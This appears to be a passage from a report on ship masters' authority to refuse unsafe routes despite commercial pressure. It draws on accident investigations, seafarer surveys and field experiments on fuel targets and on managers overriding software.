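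The master had not entered the route or the ship's details in the onboard weather program. He could have asked for weather routing through the company, but had never done so. The Dutch investigators said that concern about the paperwork for a route with pilots had influenced his decision (Linington, 2022, *Dutch Safety Board report challenges onboard authority*). The paperwork was a small burden of the kind discussed earlier, but it may have mattered because he did not see the open sea as an immediate danger.

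The court suspended the master's licence for eight weeks, two of them conditionally. The government inspector had asked for eight weeks, four of them conditional. He accused the master of breaking rules including SOLAS V/34-1, the regulation that protects a master's safety decisions. The court based its decision on a Dutch law about a good seaman's duty of care.

These two masters can be compared on the conditions for a usable veto set out earlier.

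| Condition | *El Faro* | *Eemslift Hendrika* |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Current bulletins on the bridge, but the master relied on older data | Storm warnings on board, but the master had not set up the weather program |
| Time | More than a day after sailing to change the route | Several chances to shelter |
| Competence | No advanced heavy-weather training | Master underestimated the waves |
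| A bearable cost | About eight hours; no direct evidence of pressure | Delay and pilotage paperwork; master reported pressure |
| Protection afterwards | Master unsure of his next post | Master employed through an agency |

Both masters had enough time. The clearest failures were in information and judgement, since neither man recognised how dangerous the route was. The evidence on cost and job security is weaker, although both had reasons to worry about work. Stronger protection from dismissal might not have changed either decision.

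### Two reports on overruling a master

In 2022 the Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the disciplinary court, published its recommendations on the *Eemslift Hendrika*. It recommended that Amasus use its power to instruct the master in exceptional situations where the crew and ship are, or are likely to be, in danger. According to SWZ Maritime's *Dutch Safety Board lashing system Eemslift Hendrika unsuitable for weather conditions* (2022), the Board traced the belief that a master can't receive instructions to a time when a ship at sea was on its own, whereas an office today is in regular contact with its ships.

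IMarEST's *Who exactly should command a ship…?* quotes the Board's view that the company had given "merely advice and not a direct order" because it relied on the master's good seamanship. But the Board's main conclusion was that the cargo lashings could not withstand the conditions of the voyage. An order to shelter would therefore have avoided the storm but left the lashings inadequate.

Amasus did not adopt the recommendation, replying that the master is responsible for safety decisions under international law (SWZ Maritime, *Amasus disregards Eemslift Hendrika recommendations*, 2023). The Board had written from the perspective of an owner or manager responsible for the safety of its property. A company can respect the master's authority and also use it as a reason to stay out of a difficult decision. TOTE's reliance on its masters as the experts had a similar effect.

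A month after the Dutch report was completed, a report by New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. It covered a fire on the cargo ship *Kota Bahagia* in the port of Napier in December 2020. Workers had been cutting steel fittings off a cargo of wind turbine parts, and molten metal very likely set fire to sawdust in the hold.

The master planned to clear the hatch of a crane wire, close it and flood the hold with carbon dioxide. The first firefighters arrived at 10:53 am and ordered everyone ashore. He said it then took him 20 minutes to persuade the officer in charge to accept his plan. Crew members went back on board at about noon, closed the hatch at 12:14 and released the gas about ten minutes later.

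TAIC concluded that the crew would very likely have controlled the fire sooner if they had been able to continue with the master's plan. It stressed that he kept his overriding authority even if someone else was in charge of the emergency. But the firefighters were only partly responsible for the delay, because the crew had to clear the crane wire in any case. The master had also judged it safer to obey when he heard explosions in the hold.

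The two reports are easier to reconcile than Nautilus Federation's *Master should have authority during emergencies, New Zealand report finds* (2022) suggested when it presented them as opposing sides of a debate. In Norway, the co-owner had the safer plan and the master did not follow it. In Napier, firefighters delayed the master's better plan. Both sets of investigators wanted the better-informed person to have more influence. In neither case did someone ashore overrule a cautious master to save money.

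In a letter titled *As shipmasters shoulder responsibility, they should have final authority*, MacAulay (2022), a serving captain, objects that the Dutch proposal assumes the owner's advice will be sound. In his experience, owners are far more likely to propose something unsafe than masters are to ignore good advice. He also argues that anyone who can compel a master must take responsibility for the result.

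SOLAS V/34-1 protects decisions that the master judges necessary for safety. An order to shelter from a storm does not obviously conflict with it if the master wants to stay at sea only to avoid paperwork or arrive on time. But the regulation does protect a master who refuses because he or she believes that entering a fjord in high waves would be more dangerous than staying out. An owner could therefore order a ship to slow down, wait or take shelter, provided the master remained free to decline for safety reasons, but could not order a reluctant master into a storm.

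This arrangement would suit the *Eemslift Hendrika*, but it requires office staff to know more about the danger than the master does. TOTE could not have given the *El Faro* a useful order unless somebody ashore had been watching the hurricane.

### Counting pressure across accident reports

TAIC also tested a claim of commercial pressure in its *Kota Bahagia* investigation. In interviews, crew members mentioned such pressure when explaining why they had skipped fire precautions in Napier. TAIC compared this with photographs from China, where a welder had fixed the same cargo in place. The photographs showed no fire watch, hoses or extinguishers. TAIC concluded that the lapse in Napier was not isolated and that the permit system for such work had probably become a paperwork exercise.

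The photographs are good evidence of a habit, but commercial pressure could still be its cause. If crews are always short of time in port, they may skip the same precautions everywhere. A comparison between two ports can reveal pressure only if it was unusual in one of them.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Shipping Occurrences Report* (2024) sorted the risk factors in 27 of the Board's investigation reports into eleven categories, one of which was pressure. The largest category contained 21% of the factors, so pressure accounted for at most that share. This figure is a poor measure of commercial pressure because the category includes other kinds of pressure. If a master went without sleep to keep a schedule, investigators might classify that as fatigue, which is a separate category.

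A larger count would still need a comparison with safe voyages, and accident reports don't record how often masters were under pressure on those. Suppose investigators found schedule pressure in 60 of 100 accidents. If masters were under the same pressure on 60% of safe voyages, the figure would be no evidence that pressure made accidents more likely. If they were under it on only 20% of safe voyages, accidents would be about six times as frequent with pressure as without it.

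Accident investigations also leave out most refusals that worked. In August 2015, the *El Faro* detoured around Erika and arrived without incident. The law is meant to protect this kind of decision, but the detour appears in an official report only because the ship sank a month later. Other masters may turn away from storms every week, some against the wishes of an office or a charterer, and investigators have no reason to ask them about it.

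Explicit orders, such as those telling the *Torrey Canyon*'s master to catch the tide, are the easiest kind of pressure to prove. A master who remembers losing a job over a tug bill feels pressure without being given an order, and that memory leaves no trace in the ship's files. Telephone calls can also go unrecorded. The *El Faro*'s recorder captured only the bridge's side of the three calls that night, so the master's reasons for refusing to turn are known mainly from what his officers repeated to the seamen beside them.

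## What masters and officers say in surveys, interviews and confidential reports

A master's fear of losing the next contract rarely appears in an email or on a bridge recording, but researchers can ask about it. They have surveyed and interviewed crews and sailed with them, and some seafarers write in confidence to a charity that follows up safety problems. These accounts cover ordinary voyages that no court or investigator would examine, but they come mostly from one side of a disagreement and are hard to check against a ship's records.

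### The Cardiff study of ship and shore staff

The most direct figures come from the Seafarers International Research Centre at Cardiff University, whose researchers observed nine voyages, held 400 interviews with officers and ratings (crew below officer rank) and analysed about 2,500 questionnaires from seafarers in Britain, China, Singapore, India and the Philippines. Helen Sampson, the centre's director, presented the results in 2019. Almost a third of respondents said that shore staff had prevented them from acting in the best interests of the crew, and 18% said the same about the best interests of the ship, according to Linington's *Mutual disrespect* (2019), an article for the Nautilus Federation, a group of maritime unions.

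These percentages don't count breaches of SOLAS V/34-1, although the word "prevented" is close to the regulation's language. The best interests of a crew can include better food or a day ashore, while the regulation protects only decisions necessary for safety or the environment. It is also unclear how many respondents were masters. Linington's article attributes the figures to "respondents" in the text and "officer respondents" in a caption, and a ship has several officers but only one master.

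Linington doesn't say what period the question about shore staff covered. Cardiff University's *Combatting crime and corruption in many of the world's ports* (2016), which appears to come from the same 2012 to 2016 project, reports that just over 20% of seafarers said they had dealt with drunk port officials "at some stage in their career". If the question about shore staff also covered a whole career, such incidents could be fairly rare. A yearly risk of 2% adds up to about an 18% chance of at least one incident in ten years at sea. If the question covered only the past year, incidents would be nine times as common.

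The answers also can't show who was right. The co-owner of the *Eemslift Hendrika* advised its master to shelter in a fjord. If that had been an order, the master, who expected slightly better conditions along the coast, could truthfully have told the Cardiff researchers that shore staff had stopped him from acting in the ship's best interests. Researchers would learn more by asking whether the office had pushed for more caution or for a faster voyage, and what happened next.

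### What officers do when they disagree with the office

Barely a third of the seafarers said they always told shore staff the whole truth about the situation on board. Many feared that disagreeing with a manager would get them dismissed or otherwise penalised, and Linington describes several ways they protected themselves.

Some officers carried out instructions they considered unsafe, but first demanded them in writing. Having to write the order down can make a manager think again, and a written order gives the officer something to show an investigator. But if the manager sends it, the ship is still put in danger. Other officers waited for the office to decide. This can feel safe because somebody else then makes the decision, but the ship may be sailing towards bad weather in the meantime.

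Officers also withheld information and covered up for colleagues, even after an oil spill. The office then plans the next voyage using false information about the ship. Such concealment could also affect routing software, since suppliers such as Coach Solutions use the crew's daily reports to estimate how a ship performs.

Some officers acted without approval and accepted the consequences. The law allows a master to do this for safety reasons, but seafarers thought of it as unapproved action, which suggests that many believed they needed permission.

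The same belief may explain the study's most striking case, in which a master asked to change course to avoid a typhoon and managers ashore resisted. Linington does not record the managers' reasons or whether the ship turned. They may have had a better forecast, and arguing about the forecast would be legitimate, but the master did not legally need to ask. The master of the *El Faro* had also asked for approval to take a longer route home.

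Three years earlier, the Cardiff team had urged companies to limit how far shore staff take decisions away from the ship (Sampson, Acejo and colleagues, 2016, *The relationships between seafarers and shore-side personnel*). The team also asked companies to consider the possible harmful effects of performance targets for shore staff. A manager whose target is punctual arrivals has a reason to resist a detour even when the master has a good case for it.

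### Indirect orders on Chinese tankers

Unlike surveys of seafarers, *Who Is Dominant?* (Xue, Tang and Walters, 2017) includes managers' accounts. The researchers interviewed 15 managers and 50 seafarers at two Chinese companies that operated chemical tankers. A researcher also made one voyage on each of four ships. Most of the fieldwork took place in 2011 and 2012.

Both companies had written the master's authority into their manuals, as the ISM Code requires. One company stated in its manual that no owner, charterer or other person should constrain the master's decisions. It also promised not to treat a master differently for using this authority, a kind of job protection that SOLAS V/34-1 lacks.

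Managers at first described a policy of deferring to the captain. One engineering superintendent said that the captain's decision prevailed because the captain was on the spot. On further questioning, a marine affairs manager said the office would support a captain who insisted on a decision, but could not support one who acted against the company. Another manager thought that because communications had improved, the company should approve the crew's decisions.

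The seafarers gave examples of what this meant in practice. One master was approaching a Chinese port for the first time, at night, with only one tug available. He told the company he could not berth. The company called back and ordered him to berth, and he reluctantly obeyed. A bosun, the senior rating on deck, described a ship that had turned back to shelter from heavy weather. The company asked why the master didn't dare to sail when other ships were sailing as usual, and the ship went out again.

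The charterers of the *Hill Harmony* made much the same argument when they pointed to the 360 ships that had taken the northern route. Arbitrators could take their time examining that evidence after the voyage, but the tanker's master had to answer his employers while deciding whether to face the storm.

Managers often avoided giving a direct order, because it could make them responsible for an accident. A chief engineer cited a message telling the captain that the ship was "still anchored" but that he "must ensure safety". The engineer said the crew understood this to mean they should leave. A chief officer described messages that told the captain to keep sailing if conditions allowed and then added, "You decide."

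An auditor who read these messages would see a company deferring to its master. The hidden meaning is the seafarers' interpretation, and some managers may have meant exactly what they wrote. But several crew members described the same practice, and the pressure in the bosun's story was quite open. The managers said that disagreements with crews were rare, but they would also see few disagreements if masters had learned to comply before one could start.

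Most seafarers at the first company had long-term contracts, while most at the second worked from one short contract to the next. Crews at both avoided offending managers, whose appraisals affected pay and promotion. At the second company, a bad appraisal could also mean no further work. A long-term contract may make refusing less risky, but not safe. Two companies are too few to measure the difference. Xue and colleagues think that respect for hierarchy in Chinese organisations also encouraged masters to comply.

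### Confidential reports to CHIRP

CHIRP, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme, is a British charity that takes reports from seafarers and keeps their identities confidential. It received 330 reports in 2025, from sectors including cargo shipping, fishing and yachting, according to its *Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026). CHIRP can raise a case with the company or the ship's flag state, so its reports sometimes get more checking than survey answers.

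CHIRP's report *Inappropriate pressure placed on the master* describes a large ship that had sailed with both anchors damaged. It carried a dispensation letter, a temporary permit to reach the next port, where new anchors were waiting. The charterers gave the master unusual instructions to omit the letter when reporting to the authorities before arrival, because the port would otherwise require a tug to escort the ship to its berth.

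This master was asked to omit one document and save the price of a tug, not to sail into a storm. Leaving the document out would probably have had no consequences unless the ship had needed its anchors. CHIRP considered the tug the correct precaution and criticised the ship's managers for not supporting the master's openness. It advised masters in this position to write to the company's designated person ashore. The sum may have been small, but the *El Faro*'s master had reportedly lost an earlier job over a tug bill.

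Commercial pressure can also affect vessels with nobody on board. In a case from CHIRP's *Built to Break?* (2025), an uncrewed survey vessel was due to return to port, and its marine team was worried about worsening weather. Commercial pressure led to the mission being extended beyond the vessel's planned limits, and the vessel capsized in a busy stretch of water on its way back. There was no crew on board to be put in danger, but the people in charge still had to decide whether to keep working as the weather worsened.

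Crews sometimes give too much weight to a technical target. CHIRP's *'Stop Work' Authority Saves Lives* describes a ship that came dangerously close to another because of "blind adherence to an engine performance test". A crew that holds a computed speed to meet a fuel target could create a similar danger.

CHIRP's cases are good evidence of how people apply pressure, but they can't show how often it happens. People report to CHIRP because something has gone wrong, and they have to know the charity exists. A master who refuses an unsafe request and hears no more about it has little reason to report it.

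### Rest-hour records that comply only on paper

International rules limit seafarers' working hours and require ships to record them. Inspectors can check these records, as they can check the ISM Code's statement of the master's authority, but a company can satisfy an inspector even when the protection fails on board.

*A culture of adjustment* (Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues, 2020) is a World Maritime University study of seafarers' records of work and rest hours. It draws on 71 interviews with 81 people, including seafarers, shipping company staff and port inspectors. Participants widely regarded the records as a paper exercise. Of the 20 seafarers interviewed, 17 blamed false entries on crews that were too small for the work. Fear of sanctions from shore management also played a part, especially when jobs were insecure.

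The university ran a much larger survey in 2022. In *Quantifying an inconvenient truth*, Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues (2024) analysed 6,304 valid responses from seafarers of 113 nationalities. About 88% said they exceeded the limits on working hours at least once a month, and 64.3% said they sometimes adjusted the record when this happened. Three-quarters agreed that crews usually adjusted records to avoid problems with the company. About half said they reported breaches to the company.

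| Company's response to a reported breach | Seafarers who agreed |
|---|---|
| Questions how the ship is managed | 66.7% |
| Expects the ship to adjust the record | 60.1% |
| Instructs the ship to adjust the record | 49.1% |
| Does not respond | 46.7% |
| Provides additional crew | 22.4% |

Software for recording work and rest hours did not stop crews from adjusting their records. Almost 94% of those who answered a survey question about their recording program said it warned them when they had exceeded a limit. A warning can lead a company to provide more crew, but it also shows the crew which entry to change. Some of the people Baumler and colleagues interviewed thought the programs encouraged crews to adjust their records.

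Masters would find it harder to misreport a ship's position or speed to voyage optimisation software, because sensors transmit both automatically. They could still misreport why they left the proposed route, because they have to supply the reason themselves. If the office accepts "strong current" without comment but questions "unsafe seas", masters may choose the easier explanation. The company would then have a record of every override but know little about how often its routes frightened people.

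The survey may not be representative, despite its size. The 4,777 people who answered the question about adjusting records chose to take part after 51 organisations promoted the survey, and overworked seafarers may have been especially keen to answer. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, but that figure does not apply to a self-selected group. The charity that paid for the survey has links to the International Transport Workers' Federation, a union body, although Bhatia and colleagues say it did not influence the research.

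Still, adjusting rest records is clearly common. Even if everyone who skipped this question had always kept honest records, a third of the 9,214 people who opened the survey would still have adjusted theirs. Respondents were also admitting to their own misconduct, which people tend to understate. Accident investigations support their answers. In 2023, for instance, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reported systematic falsification of the rest records on the *BBC Marmara*.

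Long hours matter for the master's veto because tired people find it harder to check a route. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the Norwegian Maritime Authority in which 31% of seafarers felt pressure to keep working even when it threatened their safety. Cardiff University's *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care* (2025) covered 1,240 cargo ship workers and found that over a third of those on board had not had enough sleep in the previous 48 hours. The problem had grown since the university's surveys in 2011 and 2016, and lack of sleep caused by anxiety about work was particularly acute among senior officers.

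### Officers' views of routing advice and automation

Little of this research concerns AI. The Cardiff study probably gathered its data before 2017, when far fewer companies could have sent a ship a newly computed route every day. In the more recent interviews described earlier, from 2026, a captain and an engineer disagreed about how much freedom weather routing leaves a master.

A master can follow a bad route without disputing it, as one voyage shows. Sunil Kapoor, chief operating officer of the Oesterreichischer Lloyd shipping group, described the voyage in a 2026 commentary for the trade publication Splash, which the Cyprus Mail summarised. Kapoor had taken over management of a 20-year-old ship that other firms had avoided. The ship sailed to China via Cape Town, closely following weather routing advice, and met severe weather for almost ten days. The voyage damaged the ship's structure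 and may have let seawater into the holds.

The master had sent detailed daily reports to the owners, charterers and managers, and assumed that someone ashore would study them and intervene. "From my side, I was just following instructions," he said. Nobody ashore seems to have challenged the route either. Each recipient could have taken the others' silence to mean that all was well.

This master wanted more help from the office, whereas the usual complaint is about interference. Constant reporting had led him to think that other people shared responsibility for the route. Software that sends the office live data on every voyage could strengthen that impression, unless the company names someone who must check it. However, this is one executive's account of one ship, whose poor condition may have contributed to the damage. It is also unclear from the article whether the routing service used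 AI.

Some masters reject routing companies' advice. In *Master Authority*, a discussion on the gCaptain forum, a mariner writes that companies very often push ships to speed up or proceed. He also recalls refusing to follow wrong directions from routing companies his employer had hired. His post is anonymous, so his account can't be verified.

Officers seem to judge automation partly by whether they can turn it off. *Seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships* describes interviews in which bridge officers trusted autopilots but doubted that autonomous ships would cope with emergencies. The researcher Asbjørn Lein Aalberg explains that they trust autopilots because they can switch them on or off as they see fit. Captains can technically ignore routing software that only gives advice, but a captain who has to justify each departure from its advice to the charterer is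 less free to do so than to switch off an autopilot.

An article in IIMS's *The Report* (2025), a magazine for marine surveyors, likewise covers research in which maritime professionals rejected full automation. An officer who distrusts autonomous ships could still accept every computed route the office sends to save time, so this finding is weak evidence of how officers treat those daily routes. In Bhatia and colleagues' survey, about two-thirds of seafarers did not think new technology had reduced their workload, which suggests it has not given them more time for checking.

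### An old complaint and the case for oversight

Masters complained about commercial pressure long before they had computers. According to Seatrade Maritime, captains who arrived late after a storm a hundred years ago would "note protest", formally declaring that the weather had caused the delay. This helped them answer accusations that they had sailed too slowly. Hard-driving operators also used one captain's fast passage to shame another who had been more cautious. A fleet dashboard now lets an office make that comparison every day during the voyage.

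This history makes it difficult to tell whether masters have lost authority. Linington reports that trust between ships and offices has declined to "disturbing" levels, but gives no earlier figures. Some managers also believe that masters once had more authority. In Splash's *Seafarers Report 2025*, the chief executive of the ship manager Dockendale says he would bring back the master's former "pride and authority". But as early as 1967, the *Torrey Canyon*'s master was under strict instructions to catch the tide. Modern communications have made it easier to question a master at sea, but memories of masters having more authority are weak evidence of how often they used to refuse instructions.

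Defenders of closer oversight can point to evidence of its benefits. A study of safety leadership for the UK government found that commitment to safety was generally high and that the ISM Code had a positive influence, though companies varied considerably. Xue and colleagues cite research on 268 accidents involving Greek ships between 1993 and 2006, which found that the share caused by human error fell from about 64% to 52% after the Code took effect. They caution that other rules changed in the same period and that companies underreport accidents.

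Opinion surveys can be biased in favour of oversight as well as against it. When IMO asked the industry about the ISM Code in 2005, the overwhelming majority of respondents considered it useful. Few of the respondents were seafarers, and the experts who ran the study suspected that people who already liked the Code were the most likely to reply.

The strongest argument for oversight is that a master can be the source of the danger. In one CHIRP case, cockroaches had infested a ship's food and bedding, and the captain threatened the crew to keep them quiet. Port inspectors missed the problem twice. The company arranged a fumigation only after CHIRP contacted the flag state, and some of the crew were reportedly asleep in their cabins when it began. In another case, a yacht's captain was also its owner, so there was no separate manager to question him. The yacht carried no flares, and all its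 fire extinguishers were expired, corroded or unusable.

SOLAS V/34-1 would not have prevented a company from intervening on either vessel, because neither captain was acting to protect safety, and correcting a master's neglect is part of the office's job. The seafarers on the Chinese tankers, by contrast, complained that the office used its influence to send them to sea when their captain thought it too dangerous.

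## Evidence from other occupations on targets, defaults and overrides

A seafarer's report that the office pressed for a faster voyage doesn't show what the seafarer would have done without the pressure. A randomised experiment can show this for a group, because researchers choose at random who receives a target. Economists have run such experiments on airline captains and on retail managers who could overrule software. The evidence from a lawsuit against an American health insurer is less certain. Managers there reportedly told staff how closely to follow a computer's prediction.

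### Fuel targets for airline captains

An airline captain's position is much like a ship master's. The captain commands the aircraft and is responsible for its safety, and the employer pays for the fuel. Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2020), in *The impact of management practices on employee productivity*, tested whether Virgin Atlantic could change how its captains used fuel without changing their contracts. The details here come from an earlier version, *A new approach to an age-old problem* (2017), which notes that the captains had "absolute authority to make all fuel-related decisions".

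The experiment ran from February to September 2014 and included all 335 eligible captains. The researchers measured what each captain did at three points in a flight:

- Before departure, captains could recalculate the fuel they needed when the aircraft's final weight came through. A load within 200 kg of the calculated amount counted as correct.
- In the air, a flight counted as efficient if it burned no more fuel than the updated flight plan projected. Captains could save fuel by asking air traffic control for shortcuts, keeping to the ideal speed and adjusting to new weather reports.
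- After landing, captains could taxi to the gate with at least one engine off.

The study randomly assigned each captain to one of four groups. J-PAL's *Managerial Practices for Improved Productivity of Skilled Workers in the UK*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, gives the size of each group. In the first, 85 captains knew only that the study was monitoring their fuel use. Another 85 also received a monthly report on how often they had done each of the three things. A third group of 81 received the report and personal targets, set 25 percentage points above their past performance. The last 84 also received reports and targets, and earned £10 for charity for each target they met.

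The pressure on the captains was mild. They received a letter promising that the study would not affect their pay or careers and was not a step towards a "fuel league table". Flight managers could not see which captain was doing what. The pilots' unions and the British aviation regulator had reviewed the plans. If a captain met at least two of the three targets in a month, the report posted to their home included the words "Well Done!"

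| Behaviour | Monitoring only, before | Monitoring only, during | Added by reports | Added by reports and targets | Added by reports, targets and donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fuel load | 42.1% of flights | 44.3% | 0.7 points | 2.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Efficient flight | 31.1% | 47.6% | 1.7 points | 3.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Engine off while taxiing | 35.2% | 50.7% | 8.1 points | 9.7 points | 8.9 points |

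The last three columns show the improvement beyond that of the monitoring-only group. Targets clearly increased efficient flying and taxiing, and adding donations had no measurable further effect. The effect on fuel loading is doubtful. The 2017 paper counts it as an improvement, but J-PAL reports that no group did significantly better on this measure than the captains who were only monitored.

Monitoring seems to have had the largest effect. In the group that received no reports or targets, the share of efficient flights rose by 16.5 percentage points, or 14.4 after the researchers allowed for weather, airports, aircraft and other differences. This rise was about four times the extra effect of the targets. Nearly nine in ten captains in the group improved.

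This part of the result is less certain because it compares the same captains before and after the announcement. The airline's policies didn't allow a comparison group that was unaware of the monitoring, so something else that happened in 2014 could explain part of the rise. Efficient flying had not been rising beforehand, but taxiing with an engine off had been rising slightly. Allowing for that trend cuts the estimated effect of monitoring on taxiing by 8.7 points.

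After the experiment ended, the monitoring-only group flew efficiently even more often, on 54.8% of flights, while the extra effect of targets on efficient flying disappeared. Gosnell and colleagues think that captains learning the company cared about fuel explains this pattern better than captains reacting to being watched. A master seeing a fleet dashboard for the first time may learn the same thing without receiving an order.

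The captains kept their formal authority, but the company gained influence over how they used it. That influence was not necessarily harmful. Turning off an unneeded engine saves fuel, and captains who met more of their targets reported greater job satisfaction. The experiment is strong evidence that targets can change what experienced professionals do, even when their pay and jobs aren't at stake, but it can't show that the captains' judgement became worse.

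Companies also have good reason to copy the method, because the letters cost only $855 per group. The researchers estimated that the whole study saved $6.1 million in fuel. A second estimate, based on the airline's engineering figures for each behaviour, was about $1 million, which would still easily cover the cost of the letters.

### What the airline experiment left out about safety

The researchers aimed to save fuel without reducing safety. The airline accepted that captains sometimes had to burn more fuel for operational reasons and treated their decisions as final. J-PAL reports that none of the groups had more delays, but the published results do not include a comparison of safety incidents between the groups.

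A comparison of accidents would have shown little anyway, because the captains made only about 12,900 flights during the experiment. By a standard statistical rule, if none of those flights had a serious accident, the true risk could still be as high as 3 in 12,900, or 1 in 4,300. An airline with that risk, making that many flights, could expect three serious accidents in eight months. An experiment of this size could therefore miss a very large increase in accident risk.

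The fuel-load measure comes closest to testing a safety margin. A captain who was uneasy about the weather and carried an extra 500 kg would have missed the standard, just like one who carried 500 kg too little. Fuel loading also changed the least of the three tasks. Captains may have been protecting their margins, or they may have made the changes that took the least effort, since the fuel calculation took two steps with pen and paper and turning off an engine was the easiest task.

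Cautious captains did not seem to respond differently from bold ones. In a survey after the experiment, the researchers asked captains to choose between lotteries with different risks, and found no systematic link between those choices and the effects of the reports and targets. Only about 60% of captains took part in the survey, and lottery choices are a poor measure of how a captain handles risk in a storm. Still, the result gives a company no reason to assume that cautious masters will ignore a fuel target.

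Targets may also change behaviour they were not meant to change. Captains in the donation group shortened their flights by an average of 90 seconds, a trivial saving on a long-haul flight, although none of their targets covered flight time. A fuel target might similarly affect how much room a master leaves around a headland, and the change would not appear in a fuel report.

The targets did leave room for caution. Captains flew about five times a month, so a captain who had flown efficiently on 34% of past flights, and therefore had a target of 59%, would need three efficient flights out of five. On the other two, the captain could burn extra fuel to avoid bad weather and still meet the target. Software that sends an alert whenever a ship leaves its advised route gives a master no such allowance.

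### Trials of fuel targets on ships

The airline method has already reached shipping. Researchers from the Virgin Atlantic study supported the start-up Signol, whose app Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement tried on its ships. According to Maritime Professional's *To Achieve Greener Shipping, "There's an App for That"* (2022), the company invited 60 masters and chief engineers on 28 ships to take part in the second half of 2021, and reported "remarkable reductions" in fuel use on individual ships.

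The maritime consultancy UMAS reviewed Signol's method and results. Clean Shipping International's *Behavioural Science Shown to Save Fuel and Emissions* quotes UMAS's finding of "a clear association" between the messages to captains and fuel use. UMAS thought it reasonable to conclude that the messages could have a significant effect. This evidence is weaker than the airline's because the seafarers volunteered for the trial and may have been unusually keen to save fuel.

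J-PAL's *Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions in the Shipping Industry* describes a proposed field experiment that may provide a stronger test. It would give ship captains personal feedback, targets and incentives through software. The researchers estimate from Bernhard Schulte's data that captains can cut carbon dioxide emissions by up to 35% through fuel-efficient practices. The shipping group NYK (2026) also announced a trial of Signol with its seafarers in April.

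The 35% saving is an upper estimate. On the 12.5-day example voyage, it would be 131 tonnes of fuel, almost five times the 27 extra tonnes that the detour burned at 14 knots. A company could therefore leave storm detours out of a fuel target and still pursue most of the savings.

A trial on ships could also study safety without waiting for accidents, because every voyage would provide data. Researchers could use weather records and the ships' positions to compare the highest waves that ships in each group sailed through. If masters with fuel targets regularly met higher waves than masters without them, the targets would be changing how much danger masters accept as well as how much fuel they waste.

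### When managers overrule the software

In the airline experiment, the company tried to influence people but left their authority intact. A company can also reduce that authority by limiting when employees may override its software. The best evidence for such limits comes from a business that sells car parts.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested whether the power to override a data-driven tool made an automobile spare-parts retailer more profitable. The tool made decisions about the company's products, and merchants, the managers responsible for the product range, could override them. Firms usually allow this because a manager may know something that is missing from the data.

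Overall, the merchants' overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions. The merchants were doing their normal jobs, with real products and money, so the result can't be dismissed as the behaviour of students in a laboratory. It seriously challenges the assumption that an experienced person with a veto will improve on a computer's decision.

Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. This is probably because software can learn from a mature product's long sales history, while a merchant may hear about demand for a new product before it appears in the data. On older products, the merchant has less to add and can still make mistakes.

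An ocean crossing in ordinary weather resembles a mature product in some ways. The software may have data from thousands of similar passages, and a master who slows down out of habit may only waste fuel. A voyage with a severe storm, an unusual cargo or a weak hatch cover is more like a new product, because there is little data and the master may have information that the software lacks. The experiment therefore supports stricter limits on routine overrides much more than it supports limits on refusing a dangerous route.

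SOLAS V/34-1 allows a company to treat routine overrides differently from those made for safety. An office can insist on the computed speed in calm weather if the master has no safety objection. But if the office decides which kind of override a master has made, it can label an inconvenient refusal as routine. The regulation leaves that judgement to the master, so a company will sometimes pay for an unnecessary detour.

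### Why profit is a poor test of rare refusals

A retailer can judge overrides by profit because its mistakes are frequent and fairly small. If a merchant drops a product that would have sold well, the loss shows up in the sales figures. A shipping company that applied the same test to storm detours could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

SOLAS V/34-1 would prohibit a company from randomly blocking some of its masters' detours to see whether they were worth the money. Such a test could also be expensive. As in the earlier examples, each detour costs $29,500 and an accident costs $20 million. If a detour removes a 1% chance of an accident, blocking it costs the parties a net $170,500 on average.

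| Detours blocked | Chance that the trial sees no accident | Apparent saving if it sees none | True average cost of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | $1.5 million | $8.5 million |
| 100 | 37% | $3.0 million | $17.1 million |
| 300 | 5% | $8.9 million | $51.2 million |

A company that blocked 50 detours would probably conclude that it had saved $1.5 million. It would have to block about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the accidents that the detours prevent. Most companies would never collect that many cases, and no responsible company would try to. The retail result is therefore good evidence about overrides with quick, visible consequences, but weak evidence about storm routes.

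The same problem affects any system in which the computer's decision is the default, taking effect unless someone intervenes. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe this arrangement at Zalando, a large European online retailer, where algorithms set the prices of most products while managers monitor them and can step in. The researchers ran two field experiments on how these interventions affect the firm's commercial performance. Commercial performance is a sensible measure for clothing prices, which a manager can correct the next day, but it would be a dangerous one for a master's decision to enter a storm, which can't be undone.

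Retail also provides examples of algorithmic errors that a person checking prices could have vetoed at once. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes an algorithm that tracked competitors' prices and ended up offering a textbook for $23 million. Another priced thousands of products at a penny, costing many small sellers up to £100,000. Preventing one error of that size could make up for many small overrides that lost money, though a short experiment might never include such an error.

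These errors were also unusually easy to spot, since anyone can see that a textbook shouldn't cost $23 million. A route through 5-metre waves looks much like one through 4-metre waves on a screen, and the difference may matter only because of how the crew has secured the cargo. A veto protects a ship from that kind of error only if the master examines the route.

People often leave a default alone when little depends on it. In the Virgin Atlantic experiment, captains in the donation group could choose one of five charities by email. Only 18 did so, and the other 67 accepted the charity the researchers had chosen. Those 67 may have been happy with it or too busy to write. The choice had no bearing on safety, so it is weak evidence of how a master would act in a storm, but it resembles the small speed and course corrections that a master might accept several times a day.

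### naviHealth and the reported 1% target

A fuel target leaves an employee free to choose how to save fuel. If a company instead sets a target for agreement with its software, every disagreement counts against the employee, even a justified one. A dispute over American health insurance is about a target of this kind.

UnitedHealth Group sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the public health insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. According to an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, internal documents showed that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the program predicted.

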